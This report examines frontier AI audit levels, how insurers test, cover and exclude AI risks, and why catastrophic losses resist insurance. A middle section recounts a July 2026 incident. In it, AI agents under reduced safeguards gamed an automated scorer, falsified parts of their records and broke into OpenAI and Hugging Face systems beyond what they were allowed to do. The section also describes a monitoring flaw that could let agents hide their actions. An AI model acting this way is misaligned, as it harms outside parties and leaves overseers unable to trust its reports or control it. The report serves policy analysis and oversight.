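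| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, including their weights; training data; all relevant staff and safety communications | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

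After three weeks at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but would be taking the company's word for most of what it could not test. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. That should expose carelessness, or a company that reports only its best results. An AAL-3 auditor may look into any decision, and someone other than the company must pay its fee. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and assumes that the company is actively trying to cheat. The paper suggests that this level might one day be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

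The higher levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, a developer may have an internal model that is riskier than the product the auditor examined. Its staff may loosen a filter the week after the test. Systems that are safe separately may do harm in combination. A developer may also protect its public product well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, vulnerable to theft.

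Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice of late 2025 as AAL-1, and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment among the first audits at that level. Calling it an audit is in tension with their statement that frontier auditing did not yet exist, and they concede that some standards in other fields would not count such limited work as an audit. They recommend that every frontier developer meet at least AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon move to AAL-2, which they expected to become practicable by mid-2026. They thought that with large investments, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

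The cost estimates are loose, as the authors say, but none looks prohibitive for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Staffing is a tighter constraint. The specialized organizations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI in total, and could not have met the demand if every developer had asked for the highest levels at once. The developer also has to be willing to open its files, which being able to pay for an audit does not guarantee.

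### How commercial demand might grow

An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one has to offer both similar terms. The careful developer may then find the price too high and not buy, which leaves the insurer with the worst risks. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would solve this by giving insurers verified information in a standard form. Insurers could also influence developers through their customers. If a bank paid lower premiums for using an audited model, it would have a reason to choose one, and developers would have a reason to submit to audits. Premiums would also give the public a rough, regularly updated measure of risk.

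Business and government buyers would save effort, since one audit could replace many separate inspections by customers with little expertise. The law has not settled how careful a company must be when it deploys frontier AI, so a buyer sued after an accident might also point to the audit as evidence of reasonable care. The argument about investors is thinner. Brundage and colleagues note that investors are taking more interest in AI risk, and they expect audits to help investors manage it.

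The authors concede that insurance is most likely to help with the operational risks of deploying and using AI, rather than the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Losing control of an unreleased model is a development risk, so insurers would have the least influence over it. Customers also have little influence over a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize selling to businesses. Other developers may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. For these reasons, the authors also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, and they discuss wider legal mandates.

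Several of the paper's authors have an interest in the answer. Two work for AIUC, which sells insurance alongside its certificates, and others work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, whose services would be in greater demand if auditing spread. The argument may still be right, but these interests are a reason to treat the paper as a proposal to create a market rather than a neutral forecast of one.

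### AVERI and the question of accountants

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes frontier auditing. He announced it on 15 January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI aims to develop standards and tools and to run pilot audits that others can build on, but it does not intend to become a regular auditor.

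AVERI accepts API credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered credits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of the money. The donors he names include the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, AIUC, and several current and former employees of frontier developers, though no current executives. AVERI therefore refuses the developers' own cash but accepts gifts from their staff and from AIUC, which would gain if insurers began to rely on audits.

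The paper proposes stricter rules for auditors. Lead auditors should not own shares in the company they examine, and staff should observe a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a developer. Fees should never depend on the findings. An auditing firm should avoid relying on any one client for much of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, but that may be impractical with so few frontier developers. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

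Under these rules, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggested that insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay instead, and wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. They favoured looking closely at insurers, which lose money if an audit is wrong, but acknowledged little evidence on how well any of these alternatives works.

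Accounting firms routinely attest to companies' statements, and Brundage and colleagues name them as potential auditors of frontier developers, perhaps in partnership with technical specialists. But their survey of practice at the end of 2025 describes no case of an accounting firm attesting that a developer had followed its frontier safety framework. Schellman's certificate for Anthropic covered a management system rather than compliance with the framework. Part of the difficulty is that, according to the survey, developers had made few claims specific enough to verify. An accountant could confirm that a developer ran a promised test before a certain date, but could hardly confirm a vague claim that its safeguards were effective. In September 2026 Anthropic reached an agreement with a large professional firm, Accenture, but Accenture is a consultancy, and its task was to place evaluators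 inside Anthropic. NPR reports that Accenture also had a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its products.

### The unauthorized access of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards, its models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breaches mainly to a highly capable research model used only inside the company. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

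OpenAI had undergone more outside checks than most developers. It held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and METR had analysed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Outside reviewers had criticized drafts of the risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models. But the certificate covered only a management system, and the assessments concerned other models. Outside pre-release product testing could not have covered a model that OpenAI never planned to sell in that form.

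Testing one agent at a time might also have missed the danger. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the agents together achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone. Six months earlier, Brundage and colleagues had warned both that internal models might go unexamined and that parts that seem safe separately might be dangerous in combination.

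A mistake in setting up the evaluation contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing capable models, with their safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Some agents received impossible tasks, and these agents were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. According to Wijk and his co-authors, the attack grew out of an effort to learn how the automated scorer worked.

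Outside testers can make mistakes of this kind too. They have to give a model something to attack while keeping real systems out of its reach, and a badly configured environment can let the model break into the systems of someone who never agreed to take part. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later reported other incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a commercial security tester, and described them as separate from the Hugging Face attack. A developer or insurer that hires a tester for cyber capabilities therefore needs to check the tester's containment as well as its skill at finding flaws.

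### What the later reviews could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the models' behaviour and said their work would inform its own technical report. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. Their access was unusually good for an outside review of a frontier developer. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what agents had done, could question staff and request data, and could use OpenAI's models heavily enough to analyse the material quickly.

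OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's planned remedies. Yet Axios reports that warning signs had appeared weeks before the breach. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not vouch for it.

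OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from the company. A reader responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted neutral investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent because OpenAI had given outsiders access while its own inquiry was still under way.

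Their evidence had another weakness. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained records that agents had partly falsified. The falsifications they saw were all small, and agents that explained their reasons were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader. This still matters because auditors of AI agents rely heavily on such records. A financial auditor would not accept a ledger that the audited company could alter unless there was an independent way to check it.

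METR has said that a full investigation should also examine why the models behaved as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. The six-day review could establish much of what the agents did, but it did not cover training or remedies, so a customer or an insurer could not learn from it whether the same thing was likely to happen again.

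In a separate, deeper pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but worked under escort on company devices that could not leave the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They also found a possible way for agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

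The pilot's depth of access resembled AAL-2, though three weeks is closer to the time allowed for AAL-1. It also had the clearest effect of the examinations described here, since OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. But METR and Redwood have not verified those fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive details. This time, the two organizations could not independently disclose what it had removed. An underwriter deciding whether to insure OpenAI, or a bank deciding whether to buy from it, would have to rely on that summary unless the company chose to show them more.

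## What AI insurance policies covered and excluded

Underwriters decide whether an insurer accepts a risk and on what terms, usually with far less information than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. Often they do not consider AI at all. Many business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so the policyholder and the insurer may have to argue after a loss about whether the policy pays. The industry calls this silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Insurers examine AI systems mainly when they sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes losses caused by AI.

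### From application to claim

A liability policy would pay if someone else held the supplier of the online retailer's customer-service agent responsible for a loss. Before issuing one, an underwriter would want to know which model the agent runs on, what the agent does and who supervises it. Beazley, a specialist insurer, asks structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. But underwriters collected little data on how their clients used AI, according to a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants in Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace.

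The supplier's answers can become terms of the policy. Some policies that expressly cover AI apply only to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Under the first kind of policy, the supplier could lose its cover by switching to a newer model. An insurer that applied a black-box exclusion strictly could refuse almost any claim over a frontier model, because even the developers cannot fully explain how their models reach an answer.

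To get cover from AIUC, the supplier would next put its agent through the AIUC-1 tests. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says its agents underwent 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories. The testers based their scenarios on documented failures, such as invented answers and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a message or web page hijack an agent. According to AiNews, insurers use the results to judge how an agent behaves under attack before they agree to cover it.

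An invented example shows how an insurer can use test results to set a premium. Tests suggest that a supplier's AI agent wrongly promises a refund in one conversation out of 10,000. At 2 million conversations a year, that makes 200 false promises. If each costs $300 to settle, the insurer expects to pay $60,000 a year. It might charge $100,000 to allow for its expenses, its profit and the chance that the estimate is too low, and set a coverage limit of $5 million.

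Because of the limit, a catastrophe hardly affects the premium. If the agent had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss to society would be $100,000 a year, more than the expected cost of all the false refunds. But the insurer would pay at most $5 million of the $10 billion, so the disaster would add only $50 a year to its expected costs. An underwriter is unlikely to hire specialists in biological weapons to assess such a small expected cost.

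AI insurance policies differ in what triggers payment. Testudo, an insurer affiliated with Lloyd's, sells companies that use generative AI a policy triggered by lawsuits. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is triggered when an AI system misses a performance target. Munich Re and the system's seller agree on the target, such as a maximum error rate, which the seller guarantees to customers. If the system misses it, Munich Re covers what the seller owes them. Munich Re insured an AI mortgage-screening tool this way after evaluating it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the premium rises with use and that each guarantee has its own limit.

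A policy that pays out when a model underperforms suits an inaccurate mortgage tool but would miss many catastrophic failures. For example, a model that gives a terrorist correct instructions for making a pathogen has not underperformed. A policy triggered by a lawsuit could work in principle, but the victims would first have to trace the pathogen to a particular model and then persuade a court that its developer or deployer was liable.

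### The losses that affirmative policies name

A Munich Re spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company will pay up to $50 million for errors by AI models. CSIS gives the same maximum for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla, which sells AI cover backed by Lloyd's insurers. The online market guide AgentInsured, a less established source, gives the only figure for Testudo, $9.25 million per risk.

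| Product | Losses it names | Highest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below an agreed level | $50 million |
| AIUC, as sold to ElevenLabs | Hallucinations, unauthorized actions, data leaks | $50 million per insured company (AIUC's general maximum) |
| Armilla | Underperformance, hallucinations, inaccuracies, regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over the use of generative AI | $9.25 million |

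Other insurers added AI to existing policies or covered a narrower loss. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policy covers data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, as well as infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. It is available to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not to companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Coalition, a cyber insurer, pays for the response to a deepfake. The broker Gallagher Re lists underperformance, hallucinations and liability to third parties as the main risks that standalone AI insurance covers.

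None of these descriptions mentions mass-casualty misuse. The closest policy is HSB's, which the Munich Re company launched for small businesses in March 2026 and which covers bodily injury. That includes death, whether it involves a faulty machine or a weapon, so the type of harm alone would not rule out a claim. But AgentInsured describes HSB's limits as standard commercial ones, and a small business is unlikely to be sued after a pathogen attack.

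The "unauthorized actions" in the ElevenLabs policy are closer to loss of control. A voice agent that gave a discount without permission would be acting against its owner's intent, and the policy could pay, though the owner could still switch the agent off. A policy that names unauthorized actions might, as worded, also apply to a much more dangerous agent, but its limit would be $50 million at most.

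### Leung's map of 55 threats

Leung and his co-authors made the most systematic comparison of what insurers say they cover. Their study, dated 6 May 2026 and revised in June, compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance items: 14 affirmative products, six ordinary lines such as cyber and directors' insurance, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. The threats come mostly from OWASP and MITRE, two security catalogues that engineers use to describe attacks on software and AI.

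Three people independently assigned one of four codes to each of the 1,430 combinations. "Affirmative" means that the product's public description names the threat or uses wording broad enough to include it. "Excluded" means that the product expressly rules the threat out, and "silent" means that it neither expressly covers nor excludes it. The fourth code means that there is no public position. The coders used AI models to find sources and check consistency, but made the final decisions themselves. When they disagreed, they discussed the evidence, and if they still disagreed, they chose the more cautious code. If the only source for a position was a single trade-press article, they coded it as silent.

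| Code | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

AIUC has the widest claimed cover, with 44 of the 55 threats. Coalition's addition to its cyber policy has 41, and Armilla has 30. Munich Re's aiSure has only 12 because it insures a specific performance guarantee.

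Leung and colleagues describe four tiers, giving examples of each rather than sorting every threat. The first tier holds threats that several products expressly insure, such as hallucinations, copyright infringement, bias and model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world changes. The second holds threats that mostly fall under silent cover, such as employees using AI tools without approval. The third holds losses that some insurers have chosen to exclude but others may insure.

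The fourth tier has three threats that strain conventional insurance. The first is an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders, a combination that lets attackers steal the data. The researchers think its owner should remove one of those abilities before looking for insurance. The second is a company deliberately exaggerating its use of AI, which resembles the intentional misconduct that insurers have long refused to cover. The third is that so many businesses rely on a few frontier models that one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The researchers consider only this threat a new insurance problem, and no product in the study covers the accumulated loss.

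The study has no category for mass-casualty misuse, and its fourth tier concerns insurers' difficulties rather than the number of people a threat could kill. Five of the 55 threats come closest to catastrophic risk:

| Threat | Affirmative | Silent | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past a model's safeguards | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Rogue agents | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| AI worms, which spread from one agent to another | 5 | 1 | 2 |
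| Offensive operations using AI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence on a few frontier models | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The study counts five products as covering rogue agents, but this is weak evidence of affirmative cover for loss of control. Under its coding rules, a general phrase such as "AI agent failure" is enough for an affirmative code, even if the insurer was thinking of mistaken refunds. The categories also describe how a system fails, without separating small harms from large ones. If a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards, the study would record the same threat whether the chatbot produced an insult or instructions for making a pathogen.

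The missing category may also reflect the catalogues more than the insurers. Security engineers wrote the catalogues to help companies protect software, so a study built on them was unlikely to include a question about pathogens. An actual policy might explicitly exclude weapons or cover injuries without mentioning their cause.

Leung and his co-authors relied on public material and did not analyse signed contracts. They call their affirmative count an upper bound, since a coder would accept a product page that advertised cover for hallucinations even if the contract excluded most of it. They also had no figures on how often insurers paid. A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between cover and incidents. Seven products covered model drift, which did not appear in the incident records, while only three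 covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers apparently covered failures they could define and price, which were not necessarily the most common harms.

### How exclusions would treat a catastrophe

Ordinary liability insurance was one of the few sources of cover a company might have had for deaths caused by AI. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a table showing how eight main lines of business insurance treated 14 AI risks. According to CSIS, 90 of the 112 combinations were excluded. Cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property caused by AI defects remained available under product liability and general liability policies.

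From January 2026, insurers could exclude claims arising out of generative AI from that cover with three optional forms from Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use. CG 40 47, the broadest, removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work (Insurance Journal, 2026).

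Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. This definition would cover every current frontier language model. Big I, an association of American insurance agents, gives the full wording in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

The usual count of these exclusions is 2,369, which Bloomberg Law describes as the number of generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. The number appears to come from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) reports that Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July, 2,369 of them already in force. But those records covered several kinds of policy, not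 only general liability. They were also counted by state, so an insurer that filed the same exclusion in 30 states would presumably count 30 times.

Even when an exclusion is in force, an insurer might never add it to a policy. AIG, for example, told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, but CSIS reports that AIG has no current plans to apply its AI exclusion. Bloomberg Law says the use of AI exclusions has been limited so far. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal thinks the rise in filings will probably lead to wider use.

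Suppose a terrorist uses Alder's model to make a pathogen, and the victims' families sue Alder. With CG 40 47 attached, its general liability policy would probably pay nothing, because the deaths arose out of generative AI. Alder's cyber policy probably wouldn't pay either. Cyber policies usually exclude bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, which cites a CNBC article.

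If Alder's shareholders then sued its directors, an exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley could remove cover for that claim too. The exclusion applies to directors' insurance, among other lines, and bars claims over any "actual or alleged" use, deployment or development of AI. It defines AI as almost any system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026). Another insurer, Hamilton, excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, Policyholder Pulse reports. A lawyer would struggle to argue that a policy with either exclusion still covered a frontier incident.

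The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and damaged no physical property, so CG 40 47 would probably have made no difference to coverage. After an attack like this, the victim or the developer would turn to its own cyber policy. A review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how such policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer might refuse to pay for what a rogue agent did. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

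Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to the spread of AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to seek cover from other insurers if theirs imposed such exclusions. Jaymin Kim, a specialist at Marsh, told CNBC that AI is a technology through which familiar kinds of harm can occur, rather than a separate class of risk.

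Kim's argument works well for a factory robot that breaks a worker's arm, because a court would handle the injury much like any other industrial accident. It is less convincing for novel harms, and Studer himself conceded that agents and autonomous decisions create some "genuinely novel exposures". As an insurance broker, Marsh also has an interest in keeping cover available.

Continuing to cover AI under ordinary policies would help victims get paid, but it would not make anyone inspect the AI. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not currently model, underwrite or price AI risks. An insurer could therefore owe money after a catastrophe without having asked about the AI system involved. An insurer that excludes AI also has no reason to ask, because it would not have to pay.

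### What insurers offered the frontier developers

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is six times the highest limit in the affirmative products, but a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for that settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

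The gap is much wider for a catastrophe. A July 2026 report by AIUC, which researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write, estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. OpenAI's reported cover would pay 0.3 per cent of that. The estimate is necessarily rough, but even a disaster a hundred times smaller would exceed the cover.

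George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover at that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance, so he benefits from publicity about a shortage. But Studer at Marsh also said there was too little capacity, although he thought that was changing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to insure a catastrophe, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes.

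OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies they would own. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some cyber and platform risks. A captive can help a developer set money aside and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. But a captive alone removes the outside check, because the developer's own subsidiary decides whether the developer is safe enough to insure. An outside reinsurer could restore some of that check by asking its own questions.

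Neither the Wall Street Journal's report nor the study by Leung and colleagues describes an insurer asking a frontier developer about dangerous capabilities or making cover depend on safeguards against them. Insurers seldom publish their questionnaires, so an underwriter may have asked privately. The nearest documented examples are Beazley's questions about how a client manages AI and AIUC-1's requirement on catastrophic misuse, which a company can meet with the developer's own test results.

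Even underwriters who asked about a frontier model might have been unable to check the answer. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted users because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, Gallagher Re concluded in June that restricted releases and outdated public tests prevented the market from evaluating frontier models, which left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Restricting access to a model to protect the public can therefore also make the model harder to insure.

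Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee who co-founded AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that regulation imposed from above is hard to get right and that companies are already retreating from voluntary promises. He sees insurance as a third way to give companies an incentive to act safely, and one that can change with the technology. Brokers and insurers likewise told the Wall Street Journal that insurers could require developers to adopt guardrails as a condition of cover, but the Journal's article names no developer that had changed a model to satisfy an insurer.

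### Whether simulation testing amounts to an audit

The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which creates "a de facto audit of the underlying tech". It adds that even a small policy can reassure regulators and investors by showing that an outside party has assessed a risk and is willing to cover it.

This description is reasonable for ordinary failures. An insurer that tests an agent thousands of times learns more than one that only reads the agent's safety policy. A bank that wants to know how often ElevenLabs' agents invent an answer would have good reason to ask for the test results.

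The number of tests still limits what they can show. If the 5,835 tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category would get about 417. Even if an agent passed all 417, its true failure rate in that category could be as high as about 0.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. (When no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*.) At 2 million conversations a year, 0.7 per cent would mean 14,000 failures. The real rate may be much lower, because the testers chose difficult cases instead of sampling real conversations at random. An attacker could also find a weakness that none of the tests covered.

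An insurer can accept that uncertainty when each failure costs a few hundred dollars, but a single failure could be intolerable if it gave someone help with a pathogen. Tests modelled on documented failures are also unlikely to include a catastrophe that has never happened. Testers would need biologists who know which answers are dangerous, and secure facilities for handling those answers, rather than more simulated refund requests.

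Competition could also keep insurers from testing more deeply. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on security. These insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. AI insurers could do better if they started with stronger tests, but a strict insurer would still risk losing clients to one that asked fewer questions.

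Simulation testing also reveals less than the frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, because an insurer testing a finished agent cannot see the developer's training records, its safety decisions or the models it uses only internally. An insurer could have tested every customer's agent without encountering the internal model that OpenAI said was mainly responsible for the July 2026 breaches.

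## Why private insurers cannot carry the largest losses

An insurer that knows more about a model's risks still has to decide how much it could afford to pay if the model caused a disaster. AIUC's July 2026 report put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion. If OpenAI let an insurer test every model it runs, including those it uses only internally, the insurer would know more about the risk than any underwriter did in 2026. Even if it found nothing wrong, it would probably refuse to cover anything close to $100 billion.

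### What makes a loss insurable

Insurers collect premiums from many policyholders to pay the few who suffer a loss. For this to work, a loss must be possible but not inevitable, limited in size and fairly rare, according to Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article on AI and cyber cover. Losses should also be independent, so that one policyholder's claim does not make another's more likely. The insurer needs enough capital to survive a bad year. It also needs policyholders to stay careful after they buy cover, despite the temptation to take more risk when someone else will pay (moral hazard).

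An agent that promises false refunds meets these conditions far better than a model that helps someone kill thousands of people:

| Condition | False refunds | Mass-casualty misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable probability | Tests and past claims give an estimate | No past event to count |
| Bounded loss | A few hundred dollars each | Possibly $100 billion or more |
| Independence | Mostly separate complaints | One event could bring claims from many policyholders |
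| Enough capital | Premiums cover most years | One claim could exceed an insurer's capital |
| Limited moral hazard | Frequent claims expose a careless client | A careless client may have no claims until the disaster |

Brookings observed early in the debate that nobody had the data or the theoretical models to estimate how frequent or how large AI losses would be. Insurers can now test agents for ordinary failures, but they cannot wait for data on catastrophes. By the 3/*n* rule, an insurer would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance was below 0.1 per cent, and the AI models would have to stay the same throughout. An underwriter could ask experts for estimates instead, but these might easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

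A policy limit bounds the insurer's loss, but everything above it stays with the developer, the victims or the government.

Insurance may also attract riskier buyers. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), firms that had suffered serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in AI cover than other firms. An insurer with thousands of clients can absorb a few bad ones, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a single careless developer could account for much of an insurer's exposure.

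The insurance industry has a formal checklist of nine criteria for insurability, which Baruch Berliner devised more than four decades ago. The Actuary's *AI Insurability* groups them as actuarial (the size and randomness of losses), market (premiums and limits) and societal (law and public policy). *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) applied the checklist to generative AI. According to CSIS, the technology failed three criteria outright and strained five more, and the Geneva Association lists excessive maximum possible losses among the main problems. The assessment covered ordinary business use of generative AI, and a frontier catastrophe would presumably do worse against the same criteria.

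### Eling's division of AI losses

In "Understanding AI risk" (2026), Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examines which AI losses insurers can handle. Homeland Security News Wire summarizes the study in *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Eling thinks carefully designed policies can cover operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, certain liability claims, and cyber incidents in which attackers use AI. He considers three kinds of loss much harder to insure: failures that hit many organizations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear, and extreme scenarios with little historical data.

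A pathogen attack planned with a frontier model could present all three of those problems. It would be extreme and unprecedented. Lawyers would argue over how to divide responsibility among the attacker, the developer and any company whose product the attacker used. If the disease spread, it would also disrupt thousands of businesses that had never bought an AI system.

Eling argues that insurers cannot treat AI as just another cyber risk. Cyber losses often begin with an outside attack, but an AI system can cause harm without one, for example through inaccurate predictions or weak oversight. An insurer that asks only about passwords and firewalls would therefore miss much of the risk.

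Eling also examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which the number of cases grew by between 29.7 and 62.2 per cent a year. This growth partly reflects wider use of AI and more thorough reporting, and he warns against treating the figures as actuarial estimates. His finding on human oversight looks more useful to an underwriter. In OECD data, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. Oversight may not explain the whole difference, since a self-driving car and a supervised AI office assistant differ in other ways.

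Eling recommends that insurers offer narrow cover with conservative limits, base prices on scenarios, and examine how clients test and supervise their models. An insurer that followed this advice would examine AI more closely than most did in 2026, but its conservative limits would mean that it didn't cover most of a catastrophic loss.

A white paper by the privacy consultancy Privcore reaches a similar conclusion. It sorts the harms of generative AI into four categories by the number, size and correlation of the claims they would produce. Insurers are highly likely to cover two of the categories, and cover for a third may be expensive. The fourth, in which many large claims arrive together, may fail Berliner's criteria for insurability.

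### The price of a $100 billion policy

A simple formula shows why size is such an obstacle:

Premium = pL + cK

Here p is the yearly chance of the loss, L is its size, K is the capital the insurer holds to pay it, and c is the yearly cost of that capital. The first term, pL, is the expected loss. The second, cK, is the payment to investors for putting up money that a disaster could wipe out.

Suppose a developer wants $100 billion of cover against a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, and investors want a return of 8 per cent a year on their capital. To be sure of paying, the insurer holds the full $100 billion. The expected loss is $0.1 billion a year, but the capital costs $8 billion a year, so the annual premium is $8.1 billion.

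| Yearly chance of loss (p) | Expected loss (pL) | Cost of capital (cK) | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $8 billion | $8.01 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $8 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion |

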